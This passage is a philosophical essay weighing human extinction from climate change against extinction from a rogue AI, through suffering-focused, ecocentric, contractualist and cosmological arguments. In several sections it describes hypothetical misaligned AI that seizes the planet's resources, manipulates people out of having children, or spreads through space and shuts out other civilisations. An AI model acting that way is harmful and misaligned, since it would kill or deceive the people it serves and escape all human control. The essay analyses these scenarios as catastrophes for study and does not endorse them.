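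Few people would claim to be that sure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one respondent called AI suffering absurdly unlikely and put its probability at one in a million (0.0001%), but added that if it did happen, it could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. On these figures, even that probability would make the expected suffering after an AI extinction ten times as great.

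This calculation is not very reliable, because nobody can tell a one in a million chance from a one in a billion chance by thinking about consciousness. The figure of 10<sup>25</sup> also assumes that the AI fills a star system with minds and that all of them suffer. If only one in a million suffered, their suffering would be ten times that of the wild animals, and AI extinction would involve less expected suffering if the chance of this outcome was below 10%.

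A suffering-focused person who is confident that machines can't suffer should therefore think extinction from AI is less bad than extinction from climate change, as long as the AI would also wipe out the animals. Someone who takes machine suffering seriously has a strong reason to think it is worse. If an AI left wildlife alone and also created minds that suffer, it would add their suffering to that of the surviving animals.

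### What nature is worth with nobody left to value it

Ecocentrists care about the living world itself, including things that can't suffer, such as forests and reefs. A natural objection is that a forest has no value when nobody is left to value it.

The philosopher Richard Routley answered this objection in 1973 with a thought experiment about the *last man*, who survives the collapse of the world and then destroys every living thing he can, as painlessly as possible. No human will ever be worse off for it. If only human interests matter, he does nothing wrong, but most people feel that he does. Routley concluded that we need an ethics in which nature matters apart from its use to us.

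A common reply is that we are judging the man's character. Burning down a forest for no reason is vandalism, and we can dislike that without believing that an unseen forest has value. We can test this reply with a case in which the last man dies peacefully, and radiation from an exploding star kills everything else a day later. If that still seems worse than the forests surviving, our reaction to the first case wasn't only about his character.

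The test isn't conclusive, because when we picture the surviving forest we may be imagining ourselves in it. But ecocentrists don't have to show that value could exist if nobody had ever valued anything. We can care now about whether the Earth will be green or bare after humans are gone, just as a dying woman can care about how her daughter's life will go after her death.

Climate change severe enough to kill everyone would first destroy much of what ecocentrists care about. Reefs and rainforests would probably be gone long before the last person. Life has recovered from past mass extinctions, though. After the end-Permian extinction, it took very roughly ten million years to become as varied as before, which is about 2% of the 500 million years assumed above.

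New species can eventually replace extinct ones. That makes up for the loss if we value the richness of life in general, but not if we value particular species, such as orangutans and blue whales.

An AI could do irreversible damage. Torres (2022), in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, argued that superintelligence is fundamentally an environmental risk, because the reasons it might kill us, mainly its need for resources, would also threaten every other creature. If told to cure cancer, it might turn the whole planet into cancer laboratories. If told to bring about world peace, it might destroy the biosphere with nuclear weapons, since there can be no war without humans. Torres therefore called for a movement against superintelligence, modelled on the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Torres has since become sceptical that AI will kill us all, but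 that doesn't change how bad the loss would be.

For an ecocentrist, an AI that stripped the Earth would be worse than a climate collapse, and even worse if it also destroyed life on other planets. But an AI that killed people with a disease specific to humans and then broke down would be the least bad outcome, because it would leave the forests standing and the climate mild. An ecocentrist would most want to avoid the sterile, mindless planet that a suffering-focused person might prefer.

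### Which aftermath pro-extinctionists would prefer

Since pro-extinctionists would prefer a world without humans, it might seem that they would welcome either disaster. Nearly all of them would condemn both.

Benatar distinguishes a *killing-extinction*, in which people are killed until none are left, from a *dying-extinction*, in which people live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He bases his case for a dying-extinction on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. On this view, never being born has an advantage over being born and no disadvantage. But people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, and killing them violates it.

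Most versions of extinction by AI are killing-extinctions, and so is climate extinction, which would come mainly through famine and war. Climate extinction is worse in one respect because it is slow. In the earlier example, nearly 20 billion more people are born during a 300-year decline, and Benatar would regard each of those births as a harm. A rapid AI extinction would prevent those births, but only by killing eight billion people who wanted to live.

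The exception is an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children. If it used honest arguments and people freely agreed, this would be a dying-extinction, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. If the AI manipulated people, they would not have given the consent that makes such an extinction acceptable.

Their opinions of the aftermath differ because they want humans gone for different reasons. Benatar's asymmetry applies to every creature that can feel, so it implies that an Earth with no life and no suffering machines would be better than one full of wild animals. The nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann went further and wanted humanity to keep developing science until it found a way to end all life in the universe. By his standard, climate extinction would come too early, since it would remove us and leave other life to suffer. An AI that spread through space,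 killed whatever it met and created no minds would come much closer to what he hoped for.

Someone whose only complaint is the misery of human lives has no reason to prefer either aftermath, since that misery ends in both.

Unlike von Hartmann, environmental pro-extinctionists want other species to outlive humanity. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people to stop having children so that other species can recover. Its members would prefer even a hot and depleted Earth to one covered in machinery. A tiny group called the Gaia Liberation Front has called for killing all humans with engineered diseases. It is one of the few groups that might welcome extinction by AI, if the AI used a pathogen that infected only humans and then left the planet alone.

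## Whether one extinction would be a greater wrong than the other

Most pro-extinctionists would condemn a disaster that caused extinction, even though they prefer that result, because they judge what people did separately from how things turned out. Other people often mix the two judgments. Suppose a storm drowns a hundred people in one village, and a man drowns a hundred in another by blowing up a dam. Many people would call the second disaster worse, but they mean that the man did something terrible, since the same number of people died in each.

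People who call extinction from AI worse than extinction from climate change may be picturing a machine that hunts people down. Those who call extinction from climate change worse may likewise be picturing a culprit, in their case rich countries that knew what their emissions were doing and carried on.

### Whether the AI would be a murderer

Extinction from rogue AI seems to involve a killer, while extinction from climate change doesn't, but a killer is a murderer only if it is a moral agent. Philosophers usually say that a moral agent has to understand moral reasons and be able to act on them. A tiger that stalks and eats a villager isn't a murderer, because it can't ask itself whether it ought to stop.

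A rogue AI would probably understand morality well enough to predict what people would object to, and might be able to explain why killing everyone is wrong. It might still be unable to act on that understanding if its goals gave human lives no weight. For much the same reason, philosophers disagree about whether human psychopaths are morally responsible. The extinction would be the largest murder ever if understanding is enough for responsibility. But if a murderer must also be capable of caring, then the AI, like a landslide, could not be blamed, and only the people who set it off would be responsible.

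AI could also cause human extinction without anyone intending it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts AI disasters that kill all or nearly all humans by who intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. In its story of an unintended extinction, robots take over almost all paid work and gain legal rights. Solar panels become more profitable than farmland, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years. Machines kill some violent protesters, but nobody sets out to end humanity. This is a lot like climate extinction, since people starve as a side effect of an economy that others find profitable.

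Climate extinction could also involve intentional killing. Critch and Tsimerman count a disaster as intentional if somebody meant to kill some people and nearly everyone died. They compare this to the legal doctrine of *transferred intent*, which treats the unplanned deaths from a murder as murders too. In the climate scenario that ends in nuclear war, the leaders who launched the missiles meant to kill many people, so by this rule they also murdered those who starved when the smoke ruined the harvests.

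### Who answers for what an AI does

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* for machines that learn. Their makers can't fully predict or control what they will do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, but it also seems pointless to blame the machines. Robert Sparrow later made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If the gap covered everything such a machine did, an AI could kill eight billion people without anyone being at fault.

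Being unable to predict exactly what a rogue AI would do is unlikely to excuse its developers completely. A man who keeps a tiger in his flat is to blame when it kills a neighbour, even if he couldn't have predicted which neighbour or when. AI developers have had plenty of warning about the general danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Critch and Tsimerman call the three most cited AI researchers in history, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A developer who thinks a system has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, and builds it anyway, accepts an expected 800 million deaths. One who sincerely thinks the risk is too small to matter is less to blame, though perhaps still negligent.

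A few AI developers might not regret human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) gives estimates by Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with it because they think AIs will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think AIs will be fitter for survival. These are one researcher's guesses, in an essay that campaigns against utilitarian influence at AI companies. The essay concedes that possibly none of the influential people it names endorse extinction. Still, someone who released a dangerous system because they were content for it to replace us would come close to intending our deaths, whereas hardly anyone burns coal in the hope that humanity will die out.

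### Many hands and many chances to stop

Extinction from climate change and extinction from rogue AI would each result from both acts and failures to act. People burn coal and build AI systems, and governments may fail to regulate either activity. So it is inaccurate to say that people would cause extinction from AI but only allow extinction from climate change.

The two cases differ much more in how many people contribute. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers a man who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. He can't find a moral principle that the drive breaks, since it leaves no one worse off, and he thinks the duty to fix the climate falls mainly on governments. Parfit's example of the harmless torturers supports the opposite view. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together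 they cause agony, and Parfit thought each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together.

If the blame for eight billion deaths were divided equally among those responsible, each of 4,000 people who built the AI would answer for two million deaths, while each of two billion people who did most of the emitting would answer for four. We shouldn't take this division too literally, since two people who commit a murder together are each guilty of the whole murder. But it helps explain why people find it easier to be angry at an AI laboratory than at drivers on a motorway.

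On the other hand, people would have far more chances to prevent climate extinction. An AI company might make one fatal mistake and never get to correct it. Burning coal would lead to extinction only if several generations of governments carried on after harvests had begun to fail. Today's emitters can foresee that warming will kill many people, but they can't reasonably foresee that it will kill everyone. Someone who opened a coal mine in 2150, while crops were failing, would have much less of an excuse.

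Philosophers who write about climate justice have rarely discussed human extinction from climate change. McLaughlin, in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, blames the assumptions behind "ideal" theories. These theories typically work out how to divide duties fairly if people do their part, and climate change would never threaten the species if countries did their part in cutting emissions. McLaughlin argues that we have reason to revisit these assumptions because countries persistently fail to do their part. Climate extinction would be the most extreme result of that failure.

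### Who gains and who suffers first

The United States has emitted roughly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, while all of Africa has emitted about 3%. But poor people in hot countries have the least protection against failed harvests, so in a climate collapse many of those who did least to cause it would go hungry first. Most of the people who gained from burning coal would die of old age before the worst of the collapse, which would mostly kill people born after the burning began.

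A fast AI extinction would kill the developers' engineers and shareholders in the same week as a farmer in Niger who had never used a computer. The developers would still wrong the farmer, because he never agreed to the risk, but they would not go on profiting while he starved.

Climate extinction would be the greater injustice between rich and poor, and between generations. AI extinction would probably involve graver wrongs by particular people, especially if the developers believed their own warnings.

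### What contractualism implies

Contractualism offers a more systematic way to judge these wrongs, based on what somebody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon's version has people object on their own behalf and doesn't add their objections together, so a million people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns argues that only harms to existing people could make extinction wrong. She does not count the millions of people who would never be born, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to object. She counts the loss of rational life and civilisation only through its effects on somebody's life. On her view, extinction would therefore not be wrong if it did nothing to existing people against their will.

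Climate extinction would plainly be wrong under contractualism, and so would any AI extinction that involved killing. Anyone can reasonably reject a principle that lets a company risk their life to release a product sooner, or one that lets people emit as much as they like regardless of the effect on other people's food. Contractualism also avoids the puzzle of the Sunday drive, because it assesses the principle everybody would follow, not just one man's trip.

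But contractualists also have to consider the objections of people who would lose from a ban. Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury ones. A family that cooks on kerosene has a much stronger objection to a ban on fossil fuels than somebody who flies abroad every month. Similarly, a woman with a disease that advanced AI might soon cure can object to a long pause in AI development. She would be asking billions of healthy people to risk their lives to improve her chances, though. They could reasonably refuse if the risk was 1 in 10, but probably not if it was 1 in a billion.

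Contractualists compare the most serious individual complaints on each side rather than adding complaints up. A woman who dies at thirty in an AI attack loses perhaps fifty good years. A girl born late in a climate collapse might live through six years of hunger and then die. The girl's complaint seems more serious, which would make climate extinction the greater wrong.

This argument assumes that the starving child is entitled to complain. If only people alive when the coal burns count as "existing", she has no such entitlement, and neither do most other victims of climate extinction. Contractualists can avoid this by letting anyone who will exist object. But a different climate policy would have led to different children being born, so she still can't say that the policy made her worse off. One reply is that whoever ends up in her position can reject a principle that leaves them to starve,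 even if nobody could have given that particular child a better life. If this reply fails, contractualists have a much weaker case for considering climate extinction the greater wrong.

If Beard and Kaczmarek are right that contractualists can count possible people too, extinction is a greater wrong than Finneron-Burns allows. But this hardly affects the comparison, because either extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from existing.

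### What people say when psychologists ask

Experiments on extinction have mostly measured how bad people think it would be, and have not compared its causes. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's example. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then chose whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

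The researchers deliberately described the cause only as "a catastrophe" and varied other details. One group read about zebras dying, and another about people becoming sterile. A third got a reminder to think about the long term, and a fourth read that survivors would eventually have a future better than today in every way. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

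| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version, with human deaths | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wonderful future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

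The studies included 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant among the Americans.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. If so, most people would probably rate the two extinctions as about equally bad until reminded of what each leaves behind. The result for the wonderful future is a little hard to interpret, because that version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and some of them may have been reacting to that.

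In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two groups of Americans (185 and 251 people) and 143 people in China. In each group, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The Americans also rated a list of reasons. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the pain of the people dying, and the failure to uphold our duty to protect future generations. Failing in a duty is a reason to call conduct wrong, so people seem to consider wrongness when judging how bad extinction is.

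Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general and recommend that later studies compare answers to that question with answers about a single cause. Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment asking people directly whether extinction from climate change or from AI would be worse, or how they would judge replacement by AI.

The closest evidence comes from research on the trolley dilemma, in which a decision-maker can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that participants cared more about whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI than about which choice it made. They disliked AIs making moral decisions at all. If people react the same way to extinction, they might judge extinction caused by AI to be worse even when nothing else differs, but a dilemma involving a handful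 of deaths is weak evidence of how they would judge extinction.

### Whether guilt makes the outcome worse

Imagine two distant planets, each with eight billion people living equally good lives. A natural asteroid is heading for one, and an asteroid launched by a murderer is heading for the other. Nobody on either planet knows about the asteroids, and you can deflect only one. If the murderer's guilt makes the outcome worse, you should save the planet the murderer targeted.

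Some philosophers could accept this. W. D. Ross thought that vice is bad in itself, so a successful murder might add something bad to the world beyond the death. But suppose the murderer's target has a million fewer people than the other planet. Hardly anyone would let a million more people die just so that the deaths were accidents instead of murders. If you would save the larger planet, you think the murderer's guilt is less bad than a million deaths, or less than 0.0125% as bad as eight billion. At that weight, guilt could make one extinction worse if the two were otherwise equally bad, but it couldn't outweigh any large difference in what they do to people or leave behind.

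Unfairness is more plausibly part of the outcome. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself when some people fare much worse than others through no fault of their own. Climate extinction would tend to kill the poor before the rich, so egalitarians have a reason to rank it as worse. The usual objection is that equality can come from harming the better-off without helping anybody. A fast AI extinction would be more equal mainly because it would kill the rich as early as the poor, which wouldn't help the poor.

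Wrongdoing can also make an outcome worse by making people suffer. In a long climate collapse, the last generations might spend their lives bitter because they believe their great-grandparents could have prevented it, whereas an AI that killed without warning would leave no time for bitterness. This bitterness would make climate extinction worse, but it would hurt just as much if the belief were false and their great-grandparents had done everything they could.

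## Would other intelligent life arise or arrive after us?

On the total view, what happens after the last human dies matters far more than the blame and bitterness people feel before then. A climate extinction is much less bad if other intelligent life eventually uses the future we leave behind. In a calculation, Nikola guessed that a new species would take half a billion years to evolve on Earth and that aliens would take fifty billion to arrive. Biologists and cosmologists have tried to make better estimates, but they still disagree by many orders of magnitude.

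### Carter's hard steps

Evolution took about four billion years to produce humans, and the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly another billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that there is no obvious reason for evolution and the Sun's aging to take similar amounts of time, since evolution depends on mutation and selection while the Sun ages because of nuclear reactions in its core.

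If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster than stars age, we should have appeared long ago. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. If he is right, most planets with life never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late in their star's life.

If a billion people each had an hour to pick five locks in a row, and each lock took ten hours on average, only about 80 of them would finish. Those 80 would have spent around ten minutes on each lock, with ten minutes to spare, and could easily conclude that the locks were simple. We may be making the same mistake if we conclude from our own evolution that intelligent life arises easily.

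In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter defines a *hard step* as one that was unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are *n* hard steps, the habitable time left after the last one averages the whole habitable period divided by *n* + 1, so the time left gives a rough count of the steps. Carter first proposed one or two, when he thought life on Earth had several billion years left. As estimates of the remaining time fell to about one billion, his count rose to five or six. Popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

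In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical version of this argument. They considered four transitions (life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and assumed almost nothing about how long each usually takes, allowing any average from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then updated these assumptions using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition succeeded.

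They initially gave an 18% probability to rates at which intelligence had more than a 1% chance of evolving in the Earth's lifetime, and the update lowered this to 0.03%. About 89% of the updated probability went to rates that made the chance lower than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. There are roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars in the observable universe.

That last figure depends more on the starting assumptions than on the fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the dates fit a very long average wait and a vastly longer one equally well, so the result depends on the maximum wait they chose to allow. To find a 50% probability that intelligence had more than a 1% chance of arising, they would have had to cap the average wait at about ten billion years per transition, which they consider unreasonably low.

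These odds are also for a planet that starts with no life. After a climate extinction, Earth would still have complex cells and sexual reproduction, so only the odds of the last transition would matter. Earth could be a good place for a second intelligent species to evolve even if intelligent life is very unlikely on almost every other planet.

### Whether intelligence would be hard a second time

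*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of the steps had to be improbable. The steps are considered hard mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but the paper offers other explanations for that.

One reason an evolutionary step may look unique is that earlier instances died out and left no trace. The ancestors of plants and algae swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago and kept it as part of their cells. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but a kind of amoeba did something very similar around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of this amoeba are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would have found out.

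Another possible explanation for why Earth has only one technological species is that the first to develop prevents others from doing so. Humans may have done this to Neanderthals, though researchers still debate it. If this explanation is right, our extinction would remove the obstacle.

Mills and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that humans arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they say they have not falsified.

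Blocking can't fully explain why, as far as we know, no other animal built a civilisation, because nobody was in the way for most of those 400 million years. (Mills and colleagues note that traces of a very old civilisation would be hard to recognise.) Crows make tools and octopuses solve puzzles, although the last ancestor octopuses shared with us was probably a tiny worm. So evolution can produce a fair amount of cleverness more than once, but it is much less clear that cleverness usually leads to language and industry.

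Suppose a new technological species takes *w* billion years to evolve on average, the Earth has *T* billion years left, and the chance per year stays constant. Then:

chance of a successor on Earth = 1 − e<sup>−*T*/*w*</sup>

| Average wait (*w*) | Chance with 500 million years left | Chance with 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 400 million years | 71% | 92% |
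| 1 billion years | 39% | 63% |
| 10 billion years | 5% | 10% |
| 100 billion years | 0.5% | 1% |

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used the same formula, with an average wait of 132 million years and a billion years left, and calculated a 0.05% chance that no successor would evolve after a repeat of the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs. That estimate is far too confident, because we would see one success in our own past whether the average wait was 132 million years or 132 billion. For the same reason, the successful lock-pickers can't use their own times to judge how hard the locks are.

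Estimates of the time left vary much less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 0.8 to 1.3 billion years for complex life, and the models that Mills and colleagues cite give 1.0 to 1.9 billion years for land plants. Both ranges are longer than the 500 million years that one of Nikola's commenters suggested. But increasing the time from 500 million to one billion years at most doubles the chance of a successor, whereas that chance ranges from near certainty to almost zero across the plausible values of *w*.

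If the last step is easy, another civilisation would probably arise after a climate extinction, and an AI that kept the planet for itself would prevent something valuable. If the last step is hard, another civilisation would be unlikely anyway, so the case for calling AI extinction worse has to depend on aliens.

### What would be left to start from

A new species would have a better start if more animals survived. Carl Shulman, commenting on Harling's post, thought people were unusually hard to kill. He pointed out that if a disaster killed 99% of us, 78 million people would remain, more than the population of the Roman Empire. They would know about crop rotation and the mouldboard plough, and would have the vast supplies our civilisation had built up.

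A climate collapse severe enough to kill every human would be very unlikely to leave other large animals alive. Shulman thought that chimpanzees, if they survived, would have a good chance of developing as we did, because we shared an ancestor with them only millions of years ago. But they live in tropical forests, reproduce slowly and are already endangered, and starving people would hunt them.

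If the apes died out too, intelligent life would take surprisingly little extra time to evolve again, as long as some small mammals survived. The table shows how long our ancestors took to evolve into humans from various starting points.

| Most advanced survivors | Time our ancestors took from there | How many times that fits into 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | About 7 million years | 140 |
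| Small mammals | About 66 million years | 15 |
| Early land vertebrates | About 340 million years | 3 |
| Single cells with a nucleus | About 1.8 billion years | Less than once |

These times are optimistic because they come from the only lineage known to have evolved human-level intelligence. Still, they show that such intelligence would have enough time to evolve again if a collapse killed everything larger than a rat, but probably not if it left only microbes.

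The loss of large animals could matter much more if it undid a hard step. The usual model spaces these steps evenly through the Earth's history, which leaves room for at most one or two in the past 500 million years. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds disasters that can reverse a step. A lineage then has to reach the next stage before a disaster sends it back, so in histories that end in intelligence, the hard steps tend to be close together. If complex life is more vulnerable to disasters than simple life, the steps also cluster towards the present. The evolution of humans from early animals might therefore include several uncounted hard steps.

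Suppose each such step takes ten billion years on average and one billion years are left. A successor that needs one more step has about a 10% chance of evolving in that time. If a climate collapse also killed the animals that had already passed the previous step, a successor would need two steps, and the chance would fall to about 0.5%. Losing other large animals could therefore cut the chance of a successor twentyfold if intelligence is hard to evolve, but would hardly matter if it evolves easily.

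Climate change could also leave a successor less coal, because in the scenario where it kills everyone, people burn coal for another century or two. That would be a serious handicap for human survivors who tried to rebuild within a few thousand years. A species that took 66 million years to evolve would find new deposits, because swamps keep turning into coal and much of today's brown coal is younger than that. The descendants of apes might evolve too soon for much new coal to have formed. They could still smelt iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian producers do, and get power from rivers. Their industrial revolution might be slower and smaller, but even a delay of 100,000 years would make little difference with a billion years available.

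The later another civilisation starts, the less of the universe it could reach, because expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of range. Lukas Finnveden calculates that a civilisation starting ten billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume we could. If that volume shrinks at a constant percentage rate, a delay of 66 million years would lose about 1% of it, and a delay of half a billion years about 9%. Neither loss is large enough to change the comparison with AI extinction.

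### The grabby aliens model

Aliens could arrive even if the Earth never produced another civilisation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how soon they might arrive, starting from a second oddity about when humans appeared.

Many small stars will last far longer than the Sun. If advanced life requires *n* hard steps and is unlikely to arise on any given planet, a planet's chance of producing it is proportional to the time available raised to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Unless there are very few hard steps and long-lived planets are mostly uninhabitable, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, so we seem to be strangely early.

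Hanson and colleagues explain this with *grabby* aliens:

1. Some civilisations expand quickly, last indefinitely and prevent others like us from evolving in the space they control.
2. They will eventually fill the universe, so a species like ours has to appear before they reach its planet.
3. This deadline explains why we are early, and it means that our date is probably a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. From that we can estimate how often they begin.
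4. We don't see any. Slow expanders would take up large parts of our sky long before they reached us, whereas we would get little warning of fast ones. They must therefore travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Our date counts as evidence even if we never become grabby. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging from how things fall that you could jump 1.3 metres. You would learn about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

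Estimates from the grabby aliens model suggest that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. After a climate extinction, the descendants of a rat-like animal might build a civilisation before then, or the aliens might arrive first. Either way, somebody would probably use our part of space, whereas a rogue AI could keep others out. If the model is right, it strongly supports the view that extinction from AI is worse, at least for someone who thinks those aliens would do something worthwhile.

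The model depends on the hard steps that Mills and colleagues doubt. Without them, long-lived planets have less of an advantage, and the date we appeared is less puzzling. But technological life should then be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. More civilizations could therefore succeed us, but it would be harder to explain why we have seen no sign of them.

Our failure to see other civilisations may also be weak evidence that we are alone. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without producing anything bright enough for us to notice. If so, the lack of sightings would suggest that loud, galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but it would not rule out quiet ones. If quiet machines have already settled the nearby galaxies, a rogue AI from Earth would have less to take from anyone else.

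### Where the threefold ratio comes from

Finnveden's estimate starts from the *self-indication assumption*, under which our existence makes a universe more likely in proportion to how many observers like us it contains. If two universes are otherwise equally plausible, but one has ten civilisations and the other has ten billion, our existence makes the second a billion times more likely.

This strongly favours the view that aliens are common, but the fact that none have arrived is evidence against it. Together, they suggest that aliens are about as common as they can be without our having met them. Finnveden simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light and found that, on average, others would already hold 95% of the reachable universe by the time we got there.

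That leaves 5% for us. Without us, aliens would eventually take about 70% of this remainder, and 30% would stay empty. (The detailed results give 64% and 36%, and Finnveden rounds them in the summary.) Call our whole share 5 units, and suppose that aliens use space as well as we would and that a rogue AI's use of it is worth nothing:

- If humans survive and expand, our share is worth 5.
- If humans simply die out, aliens use 3.5 of it, so the loss is 1.5.
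- If a rogue AI takes our share, the loss is 5.

The claim that AI extinction is three times as bad comes from dividing 5 by 1.5, which gives about 3.3. The ratio would be the same whether our share of the reachable universe were 5% or 50%, because the share cancels out. More generally, suppose aliens would take a fraction *f* of our share and do *a* times as well with it as we would, and the AI's future is worth *m* times ours. The ratio is then (1 − *m*) / (1 − *af*).

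| Change to the assumptions | AI loss divided by plain extinction loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| Aliens would take only 50% of our share | 2.0 |
| Aliens would take 80% | 5.0 |
| Aliens do half as well as humans | 1.5 |
| The AI's future is worth a quarter of ours | 2.5 |
| The AI's future is half as bad as ours is good | 5.0 |

Finnveden got a range of roughly 50% to 80% by varying the simulation's inputs. The value of the aliens is much more uncertain, and astronomy won't settle it.

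The ratio also assumes that the AI would spread as far as we would have, and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If an AI could seize galaxies from aliens already there, it would threaten the other 95% as well, and extinction from AI could be far more than three times as bad. The calculation also leaves out the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth. If that were likely, extinction without a rogue AI would lose less than 1.5 units and the ratio would rise.

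The self-indication assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that it would overturn their conclusion that intelligent life is rare, but they point out that it also makes us nearly certain that the universe is enormous or infinite before we make any astronomical observations. Someone could invent a theory on which every planet has an absurd number of copies on "other planes", and the assumption would favour it for containing so many observers.

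Finnveden prefers a different argument for acting as if aliens are common. If they are, the universe contains more copies of us, who all decide as we do, so our choices matter more. This may be a good reason to *act* on that assumption, but it isn't a reason to believe that aliens would arrive after a climate extinction, so it doesn't show that AI extinction would be worse.

### Riché's higher estimate

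Maxime Riché reaches a larger ratio in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI…* (2025), a post about AIs that settle space. Riché estimates that other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources humans would have used, and would use them 90% as well as we would. Together, these estimates mean they would achieve about 75% of what we would have, so extinction without such an AI would lose only about a quarter. If an AI settled space and created nothing of value, all of it would be lost, which makes extinction from AI about four times as bad.

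Riché concludes that preventing extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered diseases is 75% less valuable than it seems to someone who ignores aliens. The same reduction would apply to preventing extinction from climate change. A misaligned AI that spread would be worse than no civilisation from Earth.

The 84% comes from Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk), which combines that model with several ways of reasoning about our existence. Riché uses a version that gives more weight to worlds where more copies of us make the same choice. Riché says the claim that others would take most of our resources is mostly wrong for someone who counts only what their own choice causes. Like Finnveden's preferred method, the 84% is therefore more useful for setting priorities than for predicting what would happen.

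The 90% is a guess. Riché thinks the true figure may be 95% to 99%, mainly because our great uncertainty about both futures shrinks any expected difference between them. That is reasonable for someone with no information about either future, but Soares gives reasons to expect humans to do much better than a random alien species, and anyone who accepts them should choose a lower number. Lowering the 90% to 50%, with the 84% unchanged, reduces the ratio from 4 to 1.7.

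### If nobody else is out there

People often estimate the number of alien civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of suitable planets by the fraction that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and so on. Using a single optimistic guess for each factor gives a large number of civilisations, so their absence looks like a paradox.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord estimate how common alien life is, using a range instead of a single guess for each factor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life arises on every suitable planet and a 50% chance that it arises on only one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The *average* number of inhabited planets is then huge, but there is still a 50% chance that ours is the only one we could ever reach. They explain that real uncertainty about the factors has much the same effect.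 They claim only that we *could* be alone, but they find a large probability of little or no alien life even with the optimistic estimates in the existing literature, so seeing no sign of it shouldn't surprise us.

If we are alone in the universe, an AI that spreads takes nothing from aliens, and Finnveden's ratio falls from 3.3 to 1. But we could be alone because the early steps toward intelligent life are hard, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. Earth has already passed those steps, so there could still be a good chance of another intelligent species evolving here after us.

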